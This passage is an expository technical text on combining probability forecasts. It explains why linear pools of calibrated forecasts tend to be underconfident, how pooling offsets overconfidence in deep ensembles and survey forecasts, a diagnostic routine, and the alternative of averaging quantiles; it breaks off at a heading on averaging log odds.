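Each component's average forecast, like the pool's, equals the overall frequency of the event, so the left side is the covariance between the pool's error, Y − p̄, and the pooled probability. Since this covariance is positive, the event tends to happen more often than forecast when the pooled probability is high, and less often when it is low. A straight line fitted to the reliability diagram has a slope of 1 + E[D]/Var(p̄), which is always above one. In the rain example the slope is 4, because the frequency of rain rises by 2/3 when the pooled probability rises by 1/6.

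This is a statement about the average. It doesn't rule out that some particular pooled probability is right, or even too extreme.

### Distributions for quantities

When forecasting a numerical quantity, the pool averages the components' distribution functions, so its PIT is the weighted average of their PITs. Gneiting and Ranjan base their Theorem 3.1 on this. The variance of an average can't exceed that of its most variable component, and it is smaller unless the components are perfectly correlated. Lower PIT variance means a more dispersed forecast, so the pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed component.

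If two components each have a PIT variance of 1/12, their PITs have correlation r, and the weights are equal, the pool's PIT variance is

(1/4)(1/12 + 1/12 + 2r/12) = (1 + r)/24.

With two equally weighted components, this variance equals 1/12 only if r is 1. If r is 0.5, the variance is 0.0625, slightly below the 0.064 for a forecaster whose standard deviation is 25 percent too large. Adding forecasters makes the underconfidence worse. With n equally weighted components and the same correlation between every pair, the variance is (r + (1 − r)/n)/12. For r = 0.5, it falls to 0.05 with five components and approaches 0.042 as n grows.

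The theorem assumes that the components sometimes differ and relies on the inference that their PITs must then sometimes differ too. In rare cases, that inference fails. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4. Two forecasters each spread half their probability evenly over a one-unit interval below 2 and the other half evenly over a one-unit interval above 2. In the half of the range where the outcome will land, both pick the right interval, and in the other half each picks by tossing a coin. Both forecasters are auto-calibrated. Their forecasts often differ, but they always give the same cumulative probability at the outcome, so their PITs are identical and the pool's PIT is uniform.

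The pool is still not auto-calibrated in this case. When the forecasters disagree about the upper half of the range, the outcome is certain to be in the lower half, but the pool gives the lower half a probability of only 1/2. The PIT histogram does not show this underconfidence.

Earlier papers proved parts of the general result. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, showed for a single event that an average with positive weights can't correctly combine two experts who disagree when each is right given what they know. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, used Fourier analysis to show that the average of two distinct calibrated densities is uncalibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that pools of calibrated forecasts for yes/no events are uncalibrated and not sharp enough. The later theorem by Gneiting and Ranjan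 covers any number of components and distributions with jumps, such as those for rainfall amounts or counts. It also gives the direction of the error and requires only that the components have the right PIT variance, not full calibration.

### Underconfidence is twice the disagreement

Krüger measures the loss. For every kernel score, a pool of realistic components with fixed weights is underconfident by exactly 2E[D]. The proof needs only two facts:

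- The pool's score is the average component score minus D, whatever the outcome.
- The pool's entropy is the average component entropy plus D. If outcomes follow the pool, they come from component i with probability wᵢ. The pool's expected score is then component i's entropy plus the divergence between the pool and that component. Averaging over the components adds D.

A realistic component's expected score equals its expected entropy. Disagreement among the components therefore lowers the pool's expected score by E[D] and raises its expected entropy by the same amount. In the rain example, the pool's expected score is 0.204 and its expected entropy is 0.241, which are 0.0185 below and above the experts' 0.222.

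Krüger's simulation, in which three equally good forecasters predict a numerical quantity, shows the same pattern. The three signals are independent with variance 1, and each forecast is centred on its forecaster's own signal, with an average variance of 3.5. Under squared error, a forecast's entropy is its variance. The expected disagreement is 2/3, so the equal-weight pool has an average variance of 4.17, while the expected squared error of its mean is 2.83. The pool's standard deviation is therefore about a fifth too large.

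Choosing the weights by their score does not prevent this underconfidence. When the components are equally accurate, the weights with the best expected score are those that maximize expected disagreement, and they also make the pool as underconfident as possible. In the simulation, these are equal weights, so stacking would converge on the most underconfident pool available.

The logarithmic score isn't a kernel score, so the factor of two doesn't hold exactly. The effect has the same direction, though, because the pool still scores at least as well as its components do on average, and its entropy is at least their average entropy.

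### How much each condition matters

The pool is underconfident only if its components differ, and the effect grows with the difference. For two equally weighted forecasts of an event, the underconfidence on the Brier score, 2E[D], is half the mean squared difference between them. A root-mean-square difference of 0.1 gives 0.005, which is too small to detect in most data sets, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.045.

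Krüger's proof needs only realistic components, not calibrated ones. If the components are not realistic, the two facts still hold, and the pool's underconfidence is 2E[D] plus the weighted average underconfidence of the components. Overconfident components make the second term negative, and it can cancel the first.

The result requires positive weights, but their values hardly matter. In the rain example, the pooled probability in the middle block is 1/3 whatever the weights are, and with positive weights no other block has that pooled probability. It never rains in the middle block, so the pool is miscalibrated for any positive weights.

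Averaging with weights estimated from past outcomes also makes calibrated forecasts underconfident if the weights are unrelated to the current forecasts and outcome, because the proof applies to each set of weights. Weights that depend on the current forecasts can instead favour whichever forecaster is likely to be right on that occasion. In Krüger's simulation, the best possible weights of this kind lowered the average CRPS from 0.96 to about 0.81, but computing them required knowing how the data were generated. When Krüger estimated such weights from 125 past outcomes, the score was 0.97, no better than with equal weights.

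Even with ideal weights, a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the component forecasts. Two climate experts who both forecast 0.9 from separate evidence can together justify a probability of 0.988, but every weighted average of their forecasts is 0.9.

### Averaging or picking a forecaster at random

A simple way to combine calibrated forecasts of an event and keep them calibrated is to draw one forecaster at random each day, using the weights as probabilities, and report that forecaster's probability unchanged. On days when the report is 0.7, the event happens 70 percent of the time whichever forecaster was drawn, because each forecaster is calibrated and the draw has nothing to do with the event.

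However, random selection is less accurate than the pool. Its expected score is the average component score, which for kernel scores is worse than the pool's by D. In the rain example, random selection has a Brier score and an entropy of 0.222, while the pool has a Brier score of 0.204 and an entropy of 0.241.

Random selection and the linear pool both draw a component with the same probabilities, but only random selection lets us know which one was drawn. For forecasts of quantities, the PIT histogram under random selection is a weighted average of the components' histograms, so it is flat if theirs are flat. The pool instead averages the components' PIT values on each occasion, and averages of values spread evenly between 0 and 1 bunch in the middle.

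Random selection is rarely a good idea in practice. It keeps the probabilities calibrated but is less accurate than pooling, and a user with enough past outcomes can often recalibrate the pool without losing that accuracy. Still, random selection shows that calibration alone is a poor reason to prefer one combining rule to another.

### Information that averaging leaves unused

In the middle block of the rain example, both experts say 1/3. Expert 1's forecast rules out block 3 and expert 2's rules out block 1, so anyone who knows both experts' records can conclude that this is block 2, where it never rains. The average is still 1/3, as it would be if both experts had the same information.

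The same happens whenever calibrated forecasters know different things. Let p* be the correct probability given all the forecasts. Each forecaster's probability is the average of p* over the occasions that forecaster can't tell apart. Averaging removes variation, so p* varies at least as much as the most variable forecast. The pooled probability varies less than the individual forecasts do on average, because their differences partly cancel. In the rain example, the standard deviation is 0.31 for p*, 0.16 for each expert and 0.08 for the pool.

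In another example from Guo and colleagues, the event has a prior probability of 1/2 and the experts' signals are independent given the outcome. Expert 1 forecasts either 1/3 or 2/3, and expert 2 forecasts either 1/6 or 3/4. The correct way to combine their forecasts is to multiply the odds.

| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Share of days | Equal-weight pool | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 26% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
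| 1/3 | 3/4 | 24% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 17% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 2/3 | 3/4 | 33% | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The pooled probability is too close to 1/2 in every row. The pool's Brier score is 0.171, slightly worse than the 0.167 of expert 2 alone, while the correct probabilities score 0.154.

The shortfall can be much larger when one forecaster is nearly certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers one calibrated expert who says 0.1 percent and another who says 50 percent. The 0.1 percent reflects very strong evidence and the 50 percent reflects no evidence either way, so the combined probability should stay low, but the linear pool gives about 25 percent.

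If one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more, the correct combination is the better-informed forecast alone. Averaging a calibrated forecaster who says 0.3 or 0.7 with one who always says 0.5 gives 0.4 or 0.6, which moves calibrated probabilities toward 0.5 without adding any information.

### When a combining formula is coherent

Dawid and colleagues asked which formulas for combining forecasts could ever be correct. They assume that the experts and the person consulting them started with the same beliefs, and that each expert then learned something more. A formula is coherent if, under some joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, each expert's forecast is the correct probability given what that expert knows, and the formula gives the correct probability given all the forecasts.

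A weighted average of two experts who sometimes disagree always fails this test. Since expert 1 is calibrated, the correct combined probability must average p₁ over the occasions when expert 1 reports p₁. If that correct probability is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, with positive weights that sum to one, expert 2's forecasts must also average p₁ on those occasions. By the same argument, expert 1's forecasts must average p₂ whenever expert 2 reports p₂. Both can be true only if the experts always agree.

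Including the shared prior probability as a third component with positive weight doesn't make the average calibrated. For the average to be calibrated, a line predicting either expert's forecast from the other's would need a slope above one. This is impossible because the product of the two slopes is the squared correlation, which can't exceed one.

A linear formula can be coherent if the prior has a negative weight. Suppose two experts want the probability that the next trial succeeds. Their shared prior is equivalent to having seen 5 successes in 10 trials, and each expert then sees a separate set of 10 new trials with 8 successes. Each reports (5 + 8)/20 = 0.65. Someone who saw all the trials would report (5 + 16)/30 = 0.70. To always match that person's answer in this setup, the formula needs a weight of 2/3 on each expert and −1/3 on the prior of 0.5. Both reports already include the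 prior, so adding them counts it twice, and the negative weight removes the excess.

The correct formula in the rain example is also linear. It gives each expert a weight of 2 and the overall frequency of 4/9 a weight of −3, which produces forecasts of 2/3, 0 and 2/3 in the three blocks.

An insurance example from Dawid and colleagues shows why the base rate matters. A broker's tables give accident rates of 11 percent for 42-year-olds and 18 percent for travelling salesmen, but none for 42-year-old travelling salesmen. Averaging the two rates gives 14.5 percent, whatever the overall accident rate. One coherent formula, which applies when the two sets of rates are unrelated across the population, adds the two rates and subtracts the overall one. If the overall rate is 8 percent, being 42 and being a travelling salesman both raise the risk, and the formula gives 21 percent. If the overall rate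 is 25 percent, both lower the risk, and the formula gives 4 percent.

Gneiting and Ranjan extended the negative result to distributions for quantities. They proved that the pool cannot be the correct distribution given all the forecasts, because the correct distribution would be calibrated and the pool is overdispersed (Theorem 3.1).

Calibration is enough to show that the average is wrong, but not to determine the right combined forecast, because it puts few constraints on how the experts' information fits together. Dawid and colleagues show that if the experts' forecasts vary continuously and are compatible with calibration, the correct formula for combining them could be one that gives only 0 or 1. Someone who knew both forecasts could then tell for certain whether the event will happen, however uncertain each expert is.

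Guo and colleagues handle this ambiguity by choosing the decision rule with the highest guaranteed payoff across all event frequencies consistent with the experts' calibration. In the rain example, only one set of frequencies is consistent, so the rule does as well as if the frequencies were known. In the example with independent signals, one action has a payoff of 3 if the event happens, and the other has a payoff of 1 if it doesn't. Their rule guarantees an average payoff of 1.64 per day, no more than a user would get by following expert 2 alone. Knowing that the signals are independent raises the average to 1.67.

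The better solution is to pool the experts' evidence instead of their probabilities. Dawid and colleagues consider this almost always impossible, because there is too much data, companies keep it confidential, or experts can't say exactly what they based their judgement on.

### Forecasters who are only roughly calibrated

This result assumes calibrated forecasts, but no real forecaster is exactly calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan acknowledge that forecasts are "hardly ever ideal in practice" and that this limits the practical relevance of coherence. Hora found that averaging overconfident experts' forecasts can improve calibration.

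The conclusion still holds when the forecasters are slightly miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues call a forecaster calibrated within ε if each probability the forecaster uses is within ε of the observed frequency. For the Brier score, the gap between such a forecaster's entropy and score is the average of (frequency − p)(2p − 1), which can't exceed ε in size. The pool is therefore underconfident whenever ε is below 2E[D]. In the rain example, the pool is underconfident even if each expert's probabilities are off by up to 3.7 percentage points. When forecasters nearly agree, D is small, and even slight overconfidence can outweigh the effect of averaging.

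Some pools of real forecasts are underconfident, but the data don't isolate the cause. Krüger pooled ten forecast distributions for each of four dollar exchange rates, based on the latest 250 to 2,500 daily observations, and tested the pools on 550 days. The pools for the Canadian dollar and the British pound were significantly underconfident under all three weighting methods. The pools for the euro and the yen were not significantly underconfident or overconfident. Averaging may explain only a small part of the underconfidence. For the Canadian dollar, the equal-weight pool had a CRPS of 0.1824 and the worst component had 0.1842, so D was at most 0.0018. Any underconfidence beyond twice that amount came from the components.

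Krüger's pools of survey-based and statistical inflation forecasts showed no significant miscalibration over about 100 quarters. Disagreement between the two components was usually small, averaging 7 percent of the equal-weight pool's entropy for current-quarter forecasts and 3 percent for forecasts a year ahead. For current-quarter forecasts, it rose to 47 percent in late 2008 and 52 percent in the second quarter of 2020, because the survey forecasters had already taken the shocks into account and the statistical model had not. The pool's distribution was widest relative to its components in those two quarters, when one component had much better information than the other.

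## When pooling improves calibration

Few real forecasters are calibrated. Experts and statistical models often produce distributions that are too narrow, so the width added by pooling offsets this error, whereas it would introduce one if the forecasts were already calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan give this as a reason the linear pool works well in practice.

Krüger's result for kernel scores gives the size of this offset. If the components are overconfident by an average of O, the pool is overconfident by O − 2E[D], where E[D] is the expected disagreement and a negative value means underconfidence. Pooling exactly cancels the overconfidence when E[D] is half of O. As long as E[D] is less than O, the gap between score and entropy is smaller for the pool than for its average component.

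### A Gaussian example

Suppose an outcome is normally distributed with an unknown mean and variance 1. Each of k forecasters estimates the mean with an independent normal error of variance t, then issues a normal distribution with variance s centred on that estimate. The squared difference between the outcome and a forecaster's estimate averages 1 + t, so a calibrated forecaster would state s = 1 + t. A forecaster who ignored the error in their estimate would state s = 1.

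With equal weights, the pool's variance is s plus the spread of the k estimates around their mean, which averages t(1 − 1/k). The mean of the estimates misses the centre by an error of variance t/k, so its squared error as a forecast of the outcome averages 1 + t/k. The pool's stated variance and actual squared error match on average when

s + t(1 − 1/k) = 1 + t/k, or s = 1 − t(1 − 2/k).

With t = 0.5 and k = 5, this gives s = 0.7. Each forecaster is overconfident, with a squared error of 1.5 against a stated variance of 0.7, and a 90 percent interval that contains the outcome only 74 percent of the time. But the pool's average variance and the squared error of its mean are both 1.1. Averaging cut the squared error by 0.4 because the forecasters' errors partly cancelled, and disagreement between the forecasters raised the stated variance by the same amount. Together these changes closed the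 gap of 0.8 between each forecaster's squared error and stated variance.

The match depends on the number of forecasters, their stated variance and the independence of their errors. In the table, only one of these changes at a time. A PIT variance of 0.083 is neutral, and higher values mean the pool is too narrow.

| Forecasters (t = 0.5) | Stated variance s | Pool's average variance | Squared error of pool's mean | Pool's PIT variance |
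|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, independent errors | 0.7 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.084 |
| Two | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.097 |
| Twenty | 0.7 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.077 |
| Five, less overconfident | 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.073 |
| Five, calibrated | 1.5 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.060 |
| Five, half of error variance shared | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.101 |

Two forecasters disagree too little to make up for their overconfidence, and twenty disagree slightly too much. The larger group still has the more accurate mean, so correcting the pool is better than removing fifteen forecasters. If the forecasters' errors are very large, the pool can be too wide however narrow the individual forecasts are. With t = 2 and k = 5, for example, the formula gives a required stated variance of −0.2, which is impossible.

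In this case, improving the forecasters' calibration makes the pool's calibration worse. When all five forecasters state the correct variance of 1.5, the pool's standard deviation is 31 percent too large.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. An error that every forecaster makes doesn't cancel in the average or show up as disagreement. If half of the error variance is shared, the pool remains overconfident even with an unlimited number of forecasters. Its stated variance is then 0.95, but its squared error is 1.25. Shared errors are probably a more realistic assumption than independent ones. Wang and colleagues note that errors rarely cancel out in practice, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information.

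Matching variances is also a weaker property than calibration. In the first row of the table, the expected squared error of the pool's mean is 1.1 however much the forecasters disagree. But the pool's variance is below 0.81 on the 10% of occasions when they agree most, and above 1.48 on the 10% when they agree least. The pool is therefore overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, although its PIT variance over the whole record is almost exactly neutral.

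### The same effect for yes/no events

The two calibrated rain experts forecast 1/3 or 2/3 over three blocks of days, and their pool had a Brier score of 0.204. If they exaggerate, saying 0 instead of 1/3 and 1 instead of 2/3, each expert's Brier score worsens from 0.222 to 0.333. The pool's score improves to 0.167, because the pool now gives the dry middle block a 0 probability of rain instead of 1/3 and still gives the other two blocks 1/2. The pool's expected calibration error (ECE) falls by half, from 0.22 to 0.11.

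The exaggerating experts' forecasts have zero entropy, so the experts are overconfident by 0.333. Their disagreement averages 0.167, exactly half of that, so the pool's score equals its entropy. The pool is still miscalibrated, since it rains on 2/3 of the days when its forecast is 1/2.

Shared evidence makes forecasts even harder to combine, even when the experts are calibrated. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) examines when the best combined probability is further from the base rate than the average forecast, and when it is closer. In one of its models, each expert sees some trials of an event and forecasts the next one. If every expert's trials are private, the best combined probability is always further from the base rate than the average. If the experts also see some of the same trials, it can be closer.

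A small case of this model shows why. Suppose all success rates are equally likely beforehand, and two experts see one shared trial and one private trial each. The shared trial and the first expert's private trial succeed, and the second expert's private trial fails. The experts forecast (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.75 and (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.5, which average to 0.625. A forecaster who saw all three trials would say (1 + 2)/(2 + 3) = 0.6. The average is too extreme because it counts the shared success twice. If all three trials had succeeded, both experts would have said 0.75, and the average would have been too moderate, because the forecast from all three trials would have been 0.8. Over many such cases the average is underconfident, as it must be when the experts are calibrated, but always moving it further from 0.5 would sometimes make it worse.

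### Overconfident experts

Hora showed the offsetting effect in equal-weight pools of experts from a large risk study. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the pool grew from one expert to five or six, and only modestly after that.

Returns diminish similarly in the Gaussian example, where five forecasters already produce 80 percent of the disagreement that an unlimited number would. The example also overshoots, which Hora does not mention when summarizing the training data. A pool of forecasters who share errors, or who are more overconfident than those in the example, would level off without overshooting.

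### Neural-network ensembles

Neural networks provide a cleaner test because researchers can change the components' confidence alone. A deep ensemble is an equal-weight linear pool of networks that usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. To change a network's confidence, researchers typically use temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature T above 1 makes the forecast less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident.

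With many classes, ECE usually compares a network's confidence (the probability it gives to its most likely class) with how often that class is correct. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured ECE on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. The Brier scores here are sums over all classes.

| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
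|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 0.411 |
| Their pool | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 0.396 |
| Pool of calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.331 |
| Pool calibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.303 |

Pooling the original, overconfident networks reduced the calibration error. After each network was calibrated with temperature scaling, pooling multiplied the error by six. The pool of calibrated networks also had a worse Brier score than the pool of uncalibrated ones.

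Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, give a simple argument for why a pool of calibrated networks can be underconfident. The pool's confidence is the average probability that the networks give to the pool's chosen class. Each network's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class, so the pool's confidence can't exceed the networks' average confidence. If the networks are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. A pool that is more accurate than its average member must then be underconfident.

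On CIFAR-100, the calibrated networks were right 70.8 percent of the time and had an ECE of 2.1 percent, so their average confidence was at most about 73 percent. The pool's average confidence can't exceed theirs, but the pool was right 78.4 percent of the time, so it was underconfident by at least 5 percentage points. The actual gap was larger because disagreement among the networks lowers the pool's confidence further.

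Wu and Gales tested several network designs on CIFAR-100, using 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for choosing temperatures. In every design they plotted, pooling the calibrated networks produced an underconfident forecast. The temperature that best calibrated the pool was consistently lower than the one that best calibrated the individual networks. Rahaman and Thiery found the same pattern when they chose a single temperature for all the networks based on the pool's score. That temperature left each network slightly overconfident and the pool nearly calibrated, much like the forecasters in the Gaussian example who state a variance of 0.7.

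Without temperature scaling, the pools in three of the four designs Wu and Gales tested had an ECE of only 1.6 to 3.2 percent. Correcting the best of these pools made almost no difference. Results like this help explain why many researchers came to believe that ensembling improves calibration by itself.

Pooling can worsen calibration when training already makes networks underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery found that mixup, which trains networks on blends of two images and their labels, typically has this effect. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with 1,000 training images, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 7.3 percent for one network to 12.4 percent for four and 13.9 percent for fifteen. The Brier score still improved, from 0.464 for one network to 0.432 for fifteen.

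Later studies found the same effect outside image recognition. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained three ensembles of 100 networks on climate simulations. The networks forecast which of four equally common categories an El Niño index would fall into for each of the next 24 months. The individual networks were well calibrated without any adjustment. Averaged over all 24 months, each pool was more accurate than any of its networks but had a worse ECE than almost all of them. The pools were underconfident mainly in their forecasts for the first few months.

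McAfee and Barnes also ran the ensembles on a simulated warmer future. The networks' errors grew, and so did their disagreement, which widened the pooled forecasts as the individual forecasts became less reliable. Disagreement was a useful warning here, unlike in the Gaussian example.

In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) trained twelve classifiers, three each of four types, to sort Reddit posts into four mental-health categories. All twelve were overconfident, and temperature scaling brought each one's ECE to between 0.4 and 1.1 percent on 22,380 test posts. The pool of all twelve had an ECE of 1.2 percent, slightly worse than any of the scaled classifiers.

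The more underconfident a pool was, the lower the temperature needed to correct it. That temperature was about 0.95 for three classifiers of the same type, 0.89 for three of different types and 0.83 for all twelve. This fits the theory, since classifiers of different types are likely to disagree more, and a larger pool includes more of that disagreement. The errors were small, partly because 85 percent of the posts belonged to one category that every classifier recognized easily.

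On 916 posts from a separately collected Reddit data set, four of the classifiers, one of each type, were overconfident, with ECEs of 7.0 to 10.5 percent. Their pool was also overconfident, but its ECE was lower, at 5.3 percent. Pooling lowered confidence on both data sets, which worsened calibration on the familiar posts but improved it on the unfamiliar ones.

### Whether to calibrate the components first

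Calibrating each component before combining them removes the overconfidence that would have offset the underconfidence that pooling introduces. In the Gaussian example, it turns a well-matched pool into one with a standard deviation 31 percent too large. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it raised the pool's ECE from 5.9 to 13.2 percent.

Averaging uncalibrated components can offset their overconfidence, but not necessarily by the right amount. It is safer to judge calibration on the pool and, with enough past outcomes, to correct the pool after averaging. Calibrating the components first still makes sense if people will also use them individually, and it may help on unfamiliar data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites evidence that calibrated components can ease the trade-off between accuracy and calibration when the data shift. Boulila and colleagues calibrated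 both the components and the pool, and advise refitting the pool's correction for each new kind of data.

Giving each component its own temperature can also change which class the pool ranks first, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out. In Wu and Gales's tests, this changed accuracy by at most 0.04 percentage points.

### A diagnostic routine

These checks show whether a pool is miscalibrated and whether pooling is the reason. They require forecasts and outcomes that were not used to fit the components or the weights.

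1. Plot every component and the pool side by side, on the same occasions and with the same bins. Use PIT histograms for quantities and reliability diagrams for events. A hump-shaped histogram or a curve steeper than the diagonal indicates underconfidence, and a U-shaped histogram or a flatter curve indicates overconfidence.
2. Look for bias before judging width. A histogram that slopes to one side means that forecasts are too high or too low, and averaging won't remove a bias that the components share.
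3. For each component and the pool, calculate the average score and the average entropy, using the Brier score or the CRPS. The score minus the entropy is the overconfidence.
4. Calculate average D from the forecasts. The pool's score should be the weighted average component score minus D, and its entropy the weighted average component entropy plus D. If either fails, there is a mistake in the code.
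5. Repeat the comparison separately for occasions with low and high D. A pool that looks fine overall may be too narrow when the components agree and too wide when they don't.

The plots from the first step usually fit one of four patterns:

| Components | Pool | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Calibrated | Disagreement offsets the components' overconfidence |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | Components share errors, or there are too few of them |
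| Calibrated | Underconfident | Pooling caused the problem |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | Components were already too cautious, and pooling added to it |

Changing the weights can't fix the last pattern for quantities. Gneiting and Ranjan's dispersion theorem shows that if every component's PIT variance is too small, every linear pool of those components also has too small a PIT variance. If the fifth step shows opposite errors at low and high disagreement, a single temperature for the pool may not be enough. *JUCAL* (2026) uses two constants for this reason, one for the members' own confidence and one for their disagreement.

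Short records limit what the third step can detect. For a yes/no event, the Brier score minus the entropy is (y − p)(1 − 2p), which has a standard deviation of at most 0.25 if the forecast is calibrated. With 100 independent outcomes, the standard error of the average can be as large as 0.025. Two equally weighted forecasts that typically differ by 0.2 make the pool less confident by only 0.02, which sampling noise could easily hide. Calculating D requires no outcomes, so even a short record can show how far pooling has lowered confidence, but it may take a much longer one to learn whether the components were overconfident enough to need it.

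## Averaging quantiles or log odds instead

A linear pool gets wider when its components disagree, even if the disagreement is only noise. Averaging the components' quantiles instead of their probabilities avoids this. For yes/no events, the main alternative is to average log odds.

### Averaging quantiles

To average quantiles, read off the value that each component gives at a probability level u, such as its 90 percent quantile, and average those values:

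F⁻¹(u) = Σ wᵢFᵢ⁻¹(u).

Averaging the forecasts' quantiles at every probability level gives a full distribution. On a plot of cumulative distribution functions, this method averages the curves horizontally, whereas a linear pool averages them vertically. The result is also called the Vincent average, after a 1912 thesis on the whiskers of white rats. Psychologists have long used it to summarize response times across subjects, according to *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022).

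The u-quantile of a normal distribution is μ + σz, where z is the u-quantile of the standard normal. For two normal forecasts with means 0 and 2 and variance 1, the average of the u-quantiles is 1 + z, so the combined forecast is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. The linear pool has the same mean but a variance of 2. Its 90 percent interval runs from −1.28 to 3.28, compared with −0.64 to 2.64 for the quantile average.

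*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, with a variance that is no higher. If you draw u uniformly from (0, 1) and put it into every component's quantile function, the weighted average of the results follows the quantile-averaged distribution. Its standard deviation can't exceed the weighted average of the components' standard deviations, so its variance can't exceed the weighted average of their variances. The linear pool's variance equals that average variance plus the weighted variance of the components' means.

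Quantile averaging can assign probability to values that every forecaster considers impossible. If one forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and another between 3 and 4, the quantile average spreads it evenly between 1.5 and 2.5. The result also depends on the scale, which isn't true of a linear pool. If two forecasters' 90 percent quantiles are 100 and 10,000 cases, averaging them gives 5,050, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 1,000.

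Quantile averaging also works on only one quantity at a time. *CALQA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averaged quantile forecasts of hourly electricity prices. The resulting 80 percent intervals contained the price in 81 to 82 percent of hours, but all 24 prices fell inside their intervals on only 30 to 33 percent of days. A linear pool of hourly forecasts would have the same limitation, but linear pooling can also combine joint forecasts for the whole day.

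### Whether disagreement is uncertainty

If exactly one of the two normal forecasts is right, with equal probability for each, the linear pool is the correct forecast by definition. If the forecasters are instead estimating the same distribution and their centres differ only by noise, there is no reason to count the gap between the centres as extra uncertainty about the outcome. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing between the rules on this basis when there are no past outcomes to test them on.

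A simulated epidemic among 1,000 people over a year illustrates the choice between linear pooling and averaging quantiles. Four models assumed different transmission rates. Two also assumed that immunity wanes, so the disease can persist and people can catch it again. An outbreak with waning immunity typically ended with either 500 to 1,000 total cases or 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept both possibilities, while the quantile average put its second peak between them, at 1,000 to 1,500. The linear pool had the better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for 84 percent of simulated outcomes.

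Waning immunity hardly affected the peak number of weekly cases because the peak came before immunity was lost. For this peak, the models differed mainly in their transmission rates, and the quantile average scored better for 54 percent of outcomes. That share rose to 71 percent when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. The simulated outcomes came from the same kinds of models as the forecasts, so the experiment did not test what happens when every model is wrong in the same way.

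Even when forecasters disagree only because of noise, the quantile average has the right width only if they state the right variance. In the earlier Gaussian example, five forecasters estimated an unknown mean with independent errors of variance 0.5. Averaging their estimates gave a squared error of 1.1, regardless of the rule used to combine their distributions.

| Variance stated by each forecaster | Quantile average's variance | Linear pool's average variance | Squared error of the mean |
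|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (very overconfident) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 (somewhat overconfident) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 (calibrated) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

When the forecasters are calibrated, both combinations are too wide. In the second row, the quantile average is right on every occasion because its width does not depend on the forecasters' disagreement, which carries no information there. But disagreement is sometimes a useful warning, as it was for the El Niño networks in a warmer climate, and quantile averaging would have removed much of it.

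### Calibration of the quantile average

Krüger proves that, under the CRPS, a quantile average of realistic components is underconfident, though its entropy is no higher than the linear pool's. The result follows from writing the CRPS as twice the average of the quantile loss over all levels. The quantile loss at level u is u times the distance between the quantile and the outcome if the outcome is above the quantile, and 1 − u times that distance if it is below.

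1. The CRPS entropy of a distribution is the integral of (2u − 1)F⁻¹(u) over u. This is linear in the quantiles, so the quantile average's entropy equals the average entropy of its components. The linear pool's entropy is higher by the disagreement D.
2. If the outcome falls between two components' quantiles, averaging those quantiles cancels part of the error. Otherwise, the loss equals the components' average loss. The quantile average therefore scores at least as well as its average component.
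3. If the components are realistic, their average score and average entropy match over many occasions. The quantile average keeps that entropy but has a better score, so it is underconfident by the amount of the improvement.

An auto-calibrated forecast must be realistic. So even if the components are auto-calibrated, their quantile average can't be, unless the outcome never falls between the components' quantiles, for example because the components are identical.

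In Krüger's simulation with three equally good forecasters, the quantile average had a CRPS of 0.95 and the linear pool 0.96. Their entropies work out to 1.05 and 1.15, respectively, so quantile averaging roughly halved the underconfidence but barely improved the score. It also scored slightly better than the linear pool when the forecasters differed in skill.

Quantile averaging may improve a forecast's shape as well as make it narrower. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared the two rules on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both when the linear pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident. Narrowing an overconfident forecast should make it worse, so they suggest that the quantile average's shape explains the improvement. For example, the linear pool of the two normal forecasts centred on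 0 and 2 is almost flat between the centres, while their quantile average peaks at 1.

Evidence on calibration is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which averaged quantiles could be overconfident, and another in which averaged intervals from the M4 forecasting competition were mostly too wide.

### Averaging log odds

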